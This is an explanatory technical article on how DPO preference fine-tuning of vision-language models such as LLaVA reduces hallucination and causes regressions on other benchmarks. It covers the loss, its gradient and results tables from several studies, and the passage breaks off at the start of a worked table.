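# Regression on tasks outside the training distribution after preference fine-tuning of vision-language models

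## What preference fine-tuning does and what counts as a regression

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in its training. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same image and question, mark one answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected, and adjust the model's weights to make chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. For VLMs, the usual purpose is to reduce hallucination, meaning text about things that the image does not show. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human checkers found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of responses from GPT-4V, then among the strongest VLMs.

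Preference fine-tuning lowers hallucination rates, but it can also make a model worse at other tasks. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard method often reduces hallucination and noticeably degrades general multimodal ability in the same run. A regression is a lower score after an update than before it, on a task that the update did not target.

### From image to answer

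Most VLMs consist of an image encoder, a connector (or projector) and a language model. *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes this structure for the LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL families of open models. The image encoder converts the picture into a sequence of vectors, the visual tokens. The connector maps each visual token to the vector width that the language model uses for words. The visual tokens and the tokens of the question then form one sequence, from which the language model computes a probability for every possible next token. It emits one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Preference fine-tuning raises or lowers the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

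Preference fine-tuning usually changes the language model and often leaves the image encoder frozen. Most of what a model can learn at this stage seems to come from changing the language model, and so does most of the regression. Zhu and colleagues tuned the two parts separately in supervised training on a series of new skills. Tuning the language model raised scores on the target skills by 31.8 points and lowered scores on held-out tests by 23.3. Tuning the encoder raised target scores by 9.6 points and lowered held-out scores by 10.8. Freezing the encoder therefore does little to prevent regression. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2024) found that supervised models lost much of their generality even with the encoder frozen throughout.

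Developers can update all the weights of the language model or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, then $B$ is $k \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $k$ or $d$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Qiu and colleagues used LoRA at rank 32 for the two LLaVA-1.5 models and full fine-tuning for the newer LLaVA-OneVision. LoRA limits the form of the change, but the product $BA$ still acts on every input that passes through the matrix, whether or not the input resembles the preference data.

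### Preference pairs and where they come from

Suppose a model is asked to describe a photograph of a kettle and two mugs on a kitchen counter. The chosen answer might be "A steel kettle stands beside two mugs on a wooden counter." The rejected one might be "A steel kettle stands beside two mugs and a bowl of fruit on a wooden counter." The answers differ only in the mention of a bowl of fruit, which is not in the photograph, so the label can only be about that object.

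In real pairs, the two answers usually differ in more than the behaviour people prefer. Yu, Yao and colleagues divide the difference into the preferred behaviour, a shallow bias that correlates with the label (the chosen answers use certain words more often, for example), and random variation in wording. Training cannot separate the first from the second. To address this, they had annotators rewrite only the hallucinated segments of an existing VLM's answers, then used the original as the rejected answer and the corrected text as the chosen one. The resulting set covers just 1,400 prompts. Its answers average 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each, and 41.2% of the corrections concern objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers.

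Ranking by a stronger model is cheaper. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of VLFeedback, which contains about 80,000 answers from 12 models, all scored by GPT-4V. A third source is deliberate corruption. Qiu and colleagues trained on 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came either from a model prompted with a weakened image or from a language model told to insert errors. The survey also covers the MMPR dataset, whose developers created rejected answers by cutting off good ones partway and having the model finish them without the image.

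Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy, and answers written by people or other models are called off-policy. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use a looser test in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, where an answer is on-policy if its probability under the model before the update exceeded a small threshold. By that test, a human correction can be off-policy even when most of its words are the model's own.

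### The objective and the loss

The older way to learn from preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model to the pairs, so that it gives chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones, and then train the VLM to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started. With the image written in, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,m,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,m)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,m)\big]$$

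Here $m$ is the image, $x$ the question, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of training prompts. The model with current weights $\theta$ gives the answer probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the update. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's distribution over answers is from the reference model's, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that distance.

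Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The model that maximises this objective has a known form: it takes the reference probability of each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, that equation gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus a term that is the same for all answers to one prompt. The usual model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the common term cancels. What is left is direct preference optimization (DPO), a classification loss on pairs:

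$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)$ is the log-ratio of an answer, $\mathcal{D}$ now holds the pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a margin into a probability.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training on the kettle pair has brought the chosen log-ratio to +2 and the rejected one to −3. The chosen caption is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected caption about a twentieth as probable. The scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen caption is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, which gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.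 Only the gap between the log-ratios enters the loss, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, even though the chosen caption would be less probable than before training.

The DPO loss multiplies the gap between the two log-ratios by $\beta$, which controls how far the model moves from the reference. A modelled preference of 0.9 requires a scaled gap of about 2.2, so the unscaled gap must reach 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only 4.4 when it is 0.5. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the loss keep pulling the model away from the reference for longer. Qiu and colleagues, who set $\beta$ to 0.2, report that larger values preserve generalisation, while smaller ones fit the preferences more closely but risk overfitting.

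Neither the RLHF formula nor the DPO formula has a term for prompts outside the training set. The RLHF penalty averages the KL divergence over the training prompts. DPO does not compute a KL divergence, and uses the reference model only for the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. A model can therefore stay close to its reference on image descriptions but drift far from it on multiple-choice questions about charts.

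### Four kinds of training

Much of the evidence on regressions in VLMs comes from kinds of training other than DPO, and results from one kind may not hold for another.

| Training | What the model learns from | Who writes the answers | Tie to the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | One given answer per prompt | People or other models, usually | None, unless developers add one |
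| DPO | A chosen and a rejected answer | Anyone; usually collected beforehand | Implicit, through the reference model |
| RLHF with a learned reward | Scores from a reward model fitted to pairs | The model itself, during training | Explicit KL penalty |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Scores from a rule, such as a match with the correct answer | The model itself, during training | KL penalty in some versions |

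Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in the given answer and has no rejected answer to push down. SFT results are therefore good evidence of what happens when many tasks share one set of weights, but weaker evidence of harms from the preference loss itself. The common algorithm for checkable rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. According to the survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, developers have applied this family of methods to video, mathematics and finding the object a phrase refers to.

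The methods also overlap more than the table's labels suggest. Several of the DPO variants in the survey, including HA-DPO and MIA-DPO, add an SFT term to the loss, and Yang and colleagues run a round of supervised LoRA training before DPO. If a score drops after such training, either the preference optimization or the supervised training may have contributed.

### What "outside the training distribution" means

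"Outside the training distribution" here means outside the preference data used in the update. Regressions typically occur on tests that the preference pairs don't cover, even when the model learned the relevant material in earlier training stages. A test can differ from the preference pairs in its images, the kind of question it asks, the form the answer must take, or whether it includes an image at all.

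Changing only the images may be the mildest shift from the training data. *TurtleAI* (2026) tests VLMs after supervised tuning to write programs that reproduce a drawing. On hand-drawn pictures, which were not in the tuning data, the two smaller models improved noticeably, but the 72-billion-parameter model gained little. *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests visual question answering on every combination of familiar and unfamiliar images and text. A low learning rate or a small number of trainable parameters was enough to prevent forgetting on unfamiliar images. Familiar images with unfamiliar text produced a different kind of forgetting.

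Answer format matters because benchmarks require particular formats. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *SEFE*, examined 15 common benchmarks and found five formats: yes/no, multiple choice, short answer, brief explanation and detailed explanation. Of the general benchmarks that Qiu and colleagues use, MME requires a yes or no, SEED-Bench a choice among options, and GQA an open-ended answer. A model just trained on 60-word descriptions faces a new format in at least the first two, and probably new kinds of question as well. A drop in one benchmark score rarely shows whether the format or the kind of question caused it.

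The last case is text-only tasks. After tuning, the Qwen2-VL models in *TurtleAI* that held up on hand-drawn pictures did clearly worse on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of plain-text programming problems, and the smaller model lost more. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024) reports a similar loss at an earlier stage, when developers first turn a language model into a VLM. That loss was far worse for writing text than for understanding it.

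### Regression, forgetting and tasks never learned

A regression is a drop in a model's score from before fine-tuning to after. Catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of an earlier ability through training on something else, is one possible explanation. Telling the two apart requires looking at individual test items as well as the average score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), a study of text-only models, sorts items by whether the model got them right before and after training, so each is retained, gained, lost, or wrong both times. A lost item is also called a negative flip. If accuracy on a 1,000-item test falls from 80% to 70%, the model may have lost 100 items and gained none, or lost 250 and gained 150. The regression is ten points either way, but the model has changed much more in the second case. In both cases,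 some of the lost items will be lucky guesses that the model did not repeat.

Items that the model got wrong both before and after preference tuning are not regressions. A VLM that never learned to read clocks will fail a clock test after tuning, but the tuning did not cause the failure. A poor score after tuning is evidence of regression only if the same model scored higher before tuning, on the same items and with the same prompt.

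A model can give fewer correct answers without having lost knowledge. Chen and colleagues distinguish superficial forgetting, where the answer is in the wrong format, from essential forgetting, where the format is right but the content is wrong. In their examples of sequential supervised tuning, a model that has since learned to locate objects answers a multiple-choice question with the coordinates of a box. After full fine-tuning on eight tasks in turn, accuracy on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test, was 2.95%. Picking letters at random would score far higher, so most of the drop must come from wrongly formatted answers. Zhu and colleagues found that, in their supervised runs, scores that fell on held-out tests after training on one skill partly recovered after training on a different skill, with no rehearsal of the old tasks. That recovery would be hard to explain if the first round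 had erased the underlying ability.

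## What one round of preference tuning improves and what it damages

Qiu and colleagues measured how one round of DPO affects hallucination and general ability in three open models: LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 13B, and the newer LLaVA-OneVision 7B. They trained each model on the same 180,000 preference pairs, in which the rejected answers were corrupted.

### Plain DPO on three LLaVA models

Some of the tests measure hallucination, which the preference pairs are meant to reduce. Object HalBench counts how many of a model's descriptions of photographs mention at least one object that is not there. One part of AMBER requires descriptions, and another consists of yes/no questions about objects, their attributes and their relations. POPE consists entirely of questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?"

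The other tests measure general ability. SEED-Bench has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. MME has yes/no questions, with separate scores for perception (such as colour, position and reading text) and cognition (common sense, arithmetic, translation and code). GQA has questions that take several steps to answer, such as what colour the cup to the left of the plate is. It lists no options, but its reference answers are single words or short phrases, so in practice it is a short-answer test. LLaVA-Bench has 60 conversational tasks, and GPT-4 grades the replies.

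| Test (before → after plain DPO) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, % of descriptions with an invented object (lower is better) | 54.7 → 43.3 | 56.3 → 39.0 | 41.3 → 34.3 |
| AMBER yes/no questions, F1 | 74.7 → 83.9 | 88.6 → 85.5 | 90.6 → 91.9 |
| POPE, F1 | 85.8 → 84.3 | 86.9 → 86.0 | 87.2 → 86.1 |
| GQA, accuracy | 62.0 → 45.3 | 63.0 → 60.9 | 59.6 → 55.0 |
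| SEED-Bench, accuracy | 66.1 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 53.5 | 75.8 → 73.7 |
| MME perception, score | 1510.7 → 1409.4 | 1496.7 → 1450.6 | 1580.4 → 1545.4 |
| MME cognition, score | 307.5 → 315.0 | 308.9 → 276.4 | 406.4 → 364.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench, score | 63.8 → 70.5 | 71.2 → 74.1 | 80.0 → 72.9 |

The 7B model improved clearly on the target. Descriptions with an invented object became about a fifth less common, and the F1 score on AMBER's yes/no questions, which combines precision and recall, rose by 9.2 points. But the model lost 16.7 points on GQA, a net loss of more than a quarter of its correct answers, along with 8.3 points on SEED-Bench and about 7% of its MME perception score. These drops are too large to be chance. SEED-Bench, for example, has 14,000 questions, so the sampling error of its score is about 0.4 points. The 2.9-point gain on LLaVA-Bench could easily be noise, because that benchmark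 has only 60 tasks.

Even on hallucination the results are mixed. After tuning, the share of the 13B model's AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination rose from 33.9% to 45.7%. The model also mentioned more of the objects actually in the pictures, up from 52.4% to 61.9%, so it probably writes fuller descriptions, with more real objects and more invented ones. For LLaVA-OneVision, the hallucinated share fell from 70.4% to 59.0%, but coverage of real objects also fell, from 74.8% to 66.5%, so some of the improvement may come from saying less. Both measures fell further with HA-DPO, an earlier DPO variant that Qiu and colleagues list for reference only. On the 7B model, it cut the hallucinated share from 36.4% to 19.7% and coverage from 51.0% to 33.6%.

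All three models lost about a point on POPE, even though it is a hallucination test. The 7B model gained on AMBER's yes/no questions but lost on POPE's. The two tests have different balances of true and false statements, so a change in how readily the model answers "yes" could explain the difference without any change in its ability to recognize what is in an image.

The tuned scores in the 7B column come from weights that the developers of the pairs had already released, and Qiu and colleagues only evaluated those weights. They separately trained the 7B model themselves on reduced versions of the same set. When they left out the easiest tenth of the pairs, the model scored 53.4 on GQA and 50.3 on SEED-Bench. Both losses reappear in this independent run, but the GQA loss is about half as large and the SEED-Bench loss nearly twice as large. The exact size of any one drop in the table probably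 depends heavily on the details of the training run.

Plain DPO is also the baseline that Qiu and colleagues set out to beat with a variant that gives easy pairs less weight. Researchers usually put less effort into tuning a baseline than their own method, so a developer who cared about GQA could perhaps have got better results from plain DPO. The models, LLaVA-1.5 (2023) and LLaVA-OneVision (2024), are also old.

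### The same model with different pairs

Qiu and colleagues repeated the 7B experiment with 10,000 pairs sampled from VLFeedback, the set scored by GPT-4V, and again with the 10,000 pairs in LLaVA-RLHF, which were ranked by people.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before DPO | 180,000 corrupted pairs | 10,000 from VLFeedback | 10,000 from LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, % (lower is better) | 54.7 | 43.3 | 49.0 | 58.3 |
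| AMBER yes/no, F1 | 74.7 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 86.6 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.1 | 57.8 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| MME perception | 1510.7 | 1409.4 | 1368.5 | 1415.9 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.8 | 70.5 | 72.1 | 68.7 |

The DPO loss function therefore does not always cause a large drop on GQA. With the smaller sets, GQA fell by only 2.2 and 1.3 points, and SEED-Bench by 2.6 and 1.6. However, the corrupted set is 18 times as large as the others and also contains a different kind of data. A run on 10,000 of the corrupted pairs would separate the effect of size from the effect of data type.

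The source of the answers is another possible explanation. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier et al., 2024) lists LLaVA-1.5 as the source of both answers in every LLaVA-RLHF pair. Only some of the models that generated VLFeedback's answers belong to the LLaVA-1.5 series. The model might therefore have written either answer in a LLaVA-RLHF pair itself, so training on these pairs may disrupt it less than training on VLFeedback.

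Training on fewer pairs did not protect every ability, however. VLFeedback lowered the model's MME perception score by 142 points, more than the corrupted set did with 18 times the data. LLaVA-RLHF did the least damage to GQA but was the least useful for descriptions, raising the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object from 54.7% to 58.3%. A developer who looked only at AMBER's yes/no questions would still have picked it as the best of the three sets for reducing hallucination.

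### Newer models

Evidence on more recent models comes mostly from papers that propose a new method and run older ones as baselines. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied two established preference methods to each of four 7-billion-parameter VLMs that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The methods were RLAIF-V, which learns from AI feedback, and OPA-DPO, which Yang and colleagues proposed to keep the preference pairs on-policy.

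The benefits were smaller than on LLaVA. On Object HalBench, the two methods reduced the share of captions with an invented object in five of the eight model-method combinations and increased it in the other three. OPA-DPO did best on MM-Eureka-7B, where the share fell from 34.0% to 29.0%. On R1-Onevision-7B it rose from 36.7% to 40.0%, although the same model's POPE scores improved by five to nine points. Newer models may need different preference pairs, since reasoning models may make different mistakes from the ones these methods were designed to correct.

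Kong and colleagues also report general test results for MM-Eureka-7B. MME perception fell from 1,596 to 1,540 with RLAIF-V and to 1,557 with OPA-DPO, a loss of 2–4%. Scores on MME cognition and VMCBench barely changed. VMCBench converts a wide range of visual question sets to multiple choice, and the untuned model scored 80.9 on it, while the tuned ones scored 80.9 and 81.4. Scores on some question sets within VMCBench changed more. RLAIF-V lowered the MathVista score from 73.3 to 69.3 and raised the score on DocVQA, which tests the reading of documents, from 91.8 to 95.3. OPA-DPO lowered the score on the part of MME that tests reading text in images from 170 to 147.5, so the two methods damaged different skills. Some of these sub-tests are small, and a few questions can change their scores by several points.

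Kong and colleagues' method, which contrasts good and damaged reasoning chains that lead to the same answer, did better than either baseline. On MM-Eureka-7B, it reduced the share of captions with an invented object to 21.3%, while MME perception rose slightly, to 1,613, so a lower perception score is not inevitable. Their training also includes a supervised warm-up on 10,000 examples, which makes it hard to say how much of the gain comes from the preference step.

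*S2H-DPO* (Shukla, Jandial and Ross, 2026) tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B on pairs that train a model to compare several images and search through them, with 20,000 pairs at each of three levels of difficulty. The paper reports that the tuned models performed as well on single images as they had before tuning. It tested this with POPE and MMStar, a multiple-choice test, so the results would not have revealed a loss like the one on GQA.

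*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) uses a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and reports that its method beat plain DPO on captioning and on two broad tests, MMMU and MMBench. This comparison doesn't show whether plain DPO did any harm.

### Nine variants against supervised training in medicine

Any extra training can change a model's scores, so a comparison with the untuned model cannot show what the preference loss itself contributes. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) included an ordinary SFT run as a control. For each of two medical VLMs, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, they sampled 10,000 instructions from the model's own training data and used them to build both the preference pairs for nine DPO variants and the SFT examples.

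Five of the variants contrast two texts for one image. Two contrast one text under two images, the original and a copy with added noise, so that the model learns to assign a higher probability to the right answer when the image is clear. The last two use both contrasts.

Kim and colleagues tested question answering on radiology and pathology images, captioning of 164 medical images, and report writing for 1,031 chest X-rays. They measured question answering by accuracy averaged over three datasets. For captions and reports, a language model split the reference text into single clinical statements and checked the output against them. Completeness is the share of these statements that the output supports, and contradiction is the share it contradicts.

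| Measure | LLaVA-Med: before | SFT | Nine DPO variants | HuatuoGPT-Vision: before | SFT | Nine DPO variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question accuracy | 38.7 | 41.0 | 39.0 to 42.0 | 49.1 | 51.9 | 49.6 to 53.2 |
| Caption completeness | 9.1 | 9.7 | 8.2 to 12.2 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.4 to 23.0 |
| Caption contradiction (lower is better) | 19.6 | 20.4 | 9.4 to 21.2 | 29.6 | 27.2 | 24.7 to 28.8 |
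| Report completeness | 15.8 | 11.0 | 10.8 to 18.3 | 21.8 | 21.9 | 21.5 to 22.8 |
| Report contradiction (lower is better) | 11.9 | 13.6 | 11.0 to 13.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 | 21.6 to 25.1 |

Every variant raised question accuracy on both models, but so did SFT. Only seven of the 18 DPO runs beat the SFT run on the same model. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of DPO on these questions may come from additional training rather than from the preferences.

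On LLaVA-Med, seven of the nine variants made X-ray reports less complete, lowering the starting score of 15.8 by between 2.7 and 5.0 points. SFT lowered it by 4.9 points, more than all but one of the variants. Much of the damage therefore probably comes from simply training on those 10,000 instructions. The two variants that improved the reports both used rejected answers that the model itself had written. When Kim and colleagues added a supervised term to one of them, its gain of 1.9 points became a loss of 2.7. But adding the term to another variant reduced its loss from 4.8 points to 2.7, so the term is not always harmful.

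HuatuoGPT-Vision hardly changed on reports, where completeness shifted by no more than a point in any variant. Kim and colleagues caution that many of the differences on captions and reports are no larger than the variation between runs, and the caption scores are especially uncertain because they come from 164 images.

DPO had a clear advantage over SFT in reducing severe misreadings of images, though the automatic scores mostly did not reflect it. Two experts read 40 captions and 40 reports from LLaVA-Med and from three tuned versions of it. Before tuning, 33 of the 40 captions contained a severe misreading, one that could compromise a diagnosis. That number fell to 20 after the DPO variant whose rejected answers contain hallucinations written by GPT-4o, but was 34 after SFT. Captions with minor misreadings rose from 3 to 12 under DPO, as some of the severe errors gave way to lesser ones.

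The experts' reading of the reports also suggests that completeness fell because the reports became less specific about anatomy. The experts counted cases where a report was too vague, for example naming the right lung when the finding was in its lower lobe. These cases rose from 9 in the original model to 22 after the same DPO variant and 24 after SFT. A vaguer report contains fewer of the reference's statements, so it scores lower on completeness even when nothing in it is false.

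Kim and colleagues then targeted the mistakes the experts had found by building pairs of answers that differ in a single detail, such as left or right. Plain DPO on 10,000 of these pairs brought LLaVA-Med's question accuracy to 45.5, compared with 42.0 for the best of the nine earlier variants and 41.0 for SFT. This is the strongest sign in the study that preferences can teach something that supervised answers do not. However, the result covers only the question sets and not X-ray reports, which the earlier variants had made worse.

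### Studies that found gains on other tasks

Preference tuning can also repair losses from earlier training. In *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, Li, Lin and Pei (2024) started from LLaVA, a model built on the text-only Vicuna. Learning to answer questions about images had made the model worse at following written instructions. On MT-Bench, a 10-point test of text conversation, Vicuna scored 6.57 and LLaVA 5.99. DPO on about 5,000 preference pairs, all about images and graded by Google's Gemini, raised LLaVA's score to 6.73, slightly above Vicuna's. Scores on two open-ended visual tests also rose, by 4.9% on MM-Vet and 6% on LLaVA-Bench.

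Preference tuning does not always harm tasks outside its data. LLaVA's MT-Bench score went up even though MT-Bench has no images and every preference pair included one. But LLaVA's instruction-following was unusually easy to improve, because the underlying language model had possessed this ability shortly before. Detailed, well-organised answers would also earn higher grades from Gemini and higher scores on MT-Bench. On tests of visual knowledge, Li, Lin and Pei report a "minimal alignment tax" compared with an earlier RLHF model, which means a smaller loss but not necessarily none.

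Several later studies report broad gains, and most of them used preference pairs that cover more than hallucination. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, turned existing instruction data into preference pairs and tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on them. They report improvements in hallucination, visual question answering and text understanding, which they credit to the variety of the instructions. The review *Multimodal Large Language Models for Text-rich Image Understanding* (2025) describes a similar result in the InternVL2 family. The InternVL2 developers combined pairs based on whether the final answer was correct with pairs for questions that have no single right answer, and the tuned model scored higher on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. If variety is the reason for these gains, it works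 by leaving fewer tasks outside the training distribution.

A claim of no loss can also depend on how researchers describe a small drop. *PEA-DPO* (2026) tested a new DPO variant on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found gains on MMStar (30.3 to 32.8), on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams (49.1 to 51.9), and on LLaVA-Bench (82.3 to 86.5). On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the score fell from 32.1 to 30.8 on the validation set and from 35.3 to 33.4 on the test set. The paper calls this comparable performance. That is fair for the 900 validation questions, where a 1.3-point drop is within sampling error. The test set has more than 10,000 questions, so its 1.9-point drop is probably a small but real regression.

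Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how much they change at once. Amirloo and colleagues at Apple note that most papers on preference tuning for VLMs introduce a new dataset, often with a different base model and method, so it is difficult to attribute an improvement to any one choice. Regressions are difficult to attribute for the same reason. In their own experiments, Amirloo and colleagues use one model, LLaVA 1.6, and vary the method and the data separately. They found that mixing stored pairs with pairs sampled from the model during training helped in some settings, particularly where the two kinds of pair had complementary effects.

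Text-only preference pairs would provide an especially demanding test, because every task with an image then lies outside the preference data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of open multimodal models whose DPO data was text only, covering reasoning, code, mathematics, safety and conversation in many languages. It reports that the first DPO stage improved the model's capability "across the board". This is the developers' own summary, and it is much weaker evidence than separate scores for image tasks before and after that stage would be.

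### Which abilities fall most often

Basic perception declines most often in the general-purpose models. MME perception fell in all five plain-DPO runs by Qiu and colleagues (three models trained on the corrupted pairs, plus the 7B model trained on each of the two smaller datasets). It also fell with both baselines that Kong and colleagues applied to MM-Eureka-7B. GQA, SEED-Bench and POPE fell in all five plain-DPO runs too, although POPE never fell by more than 1.5 points. MME cognition fell in three of those runs and rose in two.

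Open-ended conversation usually improved. LLaVA-Bench scores rose in four of the same five runs, and all the gains that Li, Lin and Pei found were on open-ended tests. So among general-purpose VLMs, scores fall more often on short-answer tests than on open-ended ones. LLaVA-OneVision is the exception, losing 7.1 points on LLaVA-Bench compared with 4.6 on GQA and 2.1 on SEED-Bench.

The two groups of tests use different scoring, so their results don't establish that preference tuning harms visual perception and helps conversation. An exact-match scorer can reject a correct answer because it is in a full sentence, whereas a language model acting as judge may reward the extra detail. Scores also vary between judges. Untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 63.8 on LLaVA-Bench in the work of Qiu and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge, and 82.3 in *PEA-DPO*, which used GPT-4o. This 18.5-point difference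 is larger than any change that tuning produced.

The pattern reverses in the medical comparison, where accuracy on the question sets rose in all 18 DPO runs and the largest losses were in free-form X-ray reports. The length of the expected answer therefore cannot fully explain the results. A likelier explanation is that they depend on how closely a test resembles the training answers in both form and content. This would also explain why pairs built from varied instructions seem to do less harm than pairs built only from image descriptions.

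## How the loss can lower the probability of good answers

DPO often lowers the probability of chosen answers, which it is meant to raise. The probability of rejected answers falls too, while the loss keeps improving. The gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, shows how this can happen.

### The DPO gradient

For a single pair, let $a=\sigma(\beta[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)])$ be the modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen answer, so that the loss is $-\log a$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-(1-\sigma(u))$. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities are constants and drop out. The chain rule then gives

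$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta(1-a)\,(g_w-g_l)$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,m)$. Each points in the direction that raises its answer's log-probability fastest. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta\beta(1-a)(g_w-g_l)$, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor $1-a$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model separates the pair. For the kettle captions, where $a$ had reached 0.62, it is 0.38.

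For a small step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\approx\eta\beta(1-a)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\approx\eta\beta(1-a)\,\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap grows by $\eta\beta(1-a)\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. A small step on one pair therefore never raises its loss, but it can lower the probability of the chosen answer. This occurs whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is larger. The probability of the rejected answer then falls even further, so the loss still decreases.

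This follows from calculus and applies to VLMs as much as to text-only models, but how often the chosen answer's probability falls has to be measured. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed the gradients for a text-only, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found that $g_w\cdot g_l$ was positive for 71.4% of test pairs. In those pairs, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's, though not always by enough to outweigh the upward push. After DPO, the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers had fallen on test prompts as well as on training prompts.

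Some researchers have argued that the fall is inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises the argument, which rests on an identity for answers sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]=-\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]\le 0$$

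Any change to the model lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own answers. This average includes good and bad answers, so the chosen ones can still become more likely if the rejected ones lose enough probability. Unless the chosen answers are distributed like typical samples from the reference model, the lower average doesn't imply that they become less likely. They may be roughly distributed this way when developers have just run SFT on the same answers.

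### A three-answer example

When both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. Which ones gain depends on the last step of the language model, which computes a score, or logit, for each possible token. The logit is the inner product of the token's fixed output vector and the hidden state, a vector that summarises the image, the question and the text so far. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

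Suppose a model is asked what colour a kettle is, and the only possible answers are "silver" (chosen), "grey" (rejected) and "red". Their output vectors, invented for this example, are (2, 0), (2, −1) and (0, 2) respectively, and the hidden state starts at (1, 0). If training changes only the hidden state, DPO moves it along the chosen vector minus the rejected one, which is (0, 1).

| Hidden state | "silver" (chosen) | "grey" (rejected) | "red" | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
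|---|---|---|---|---|
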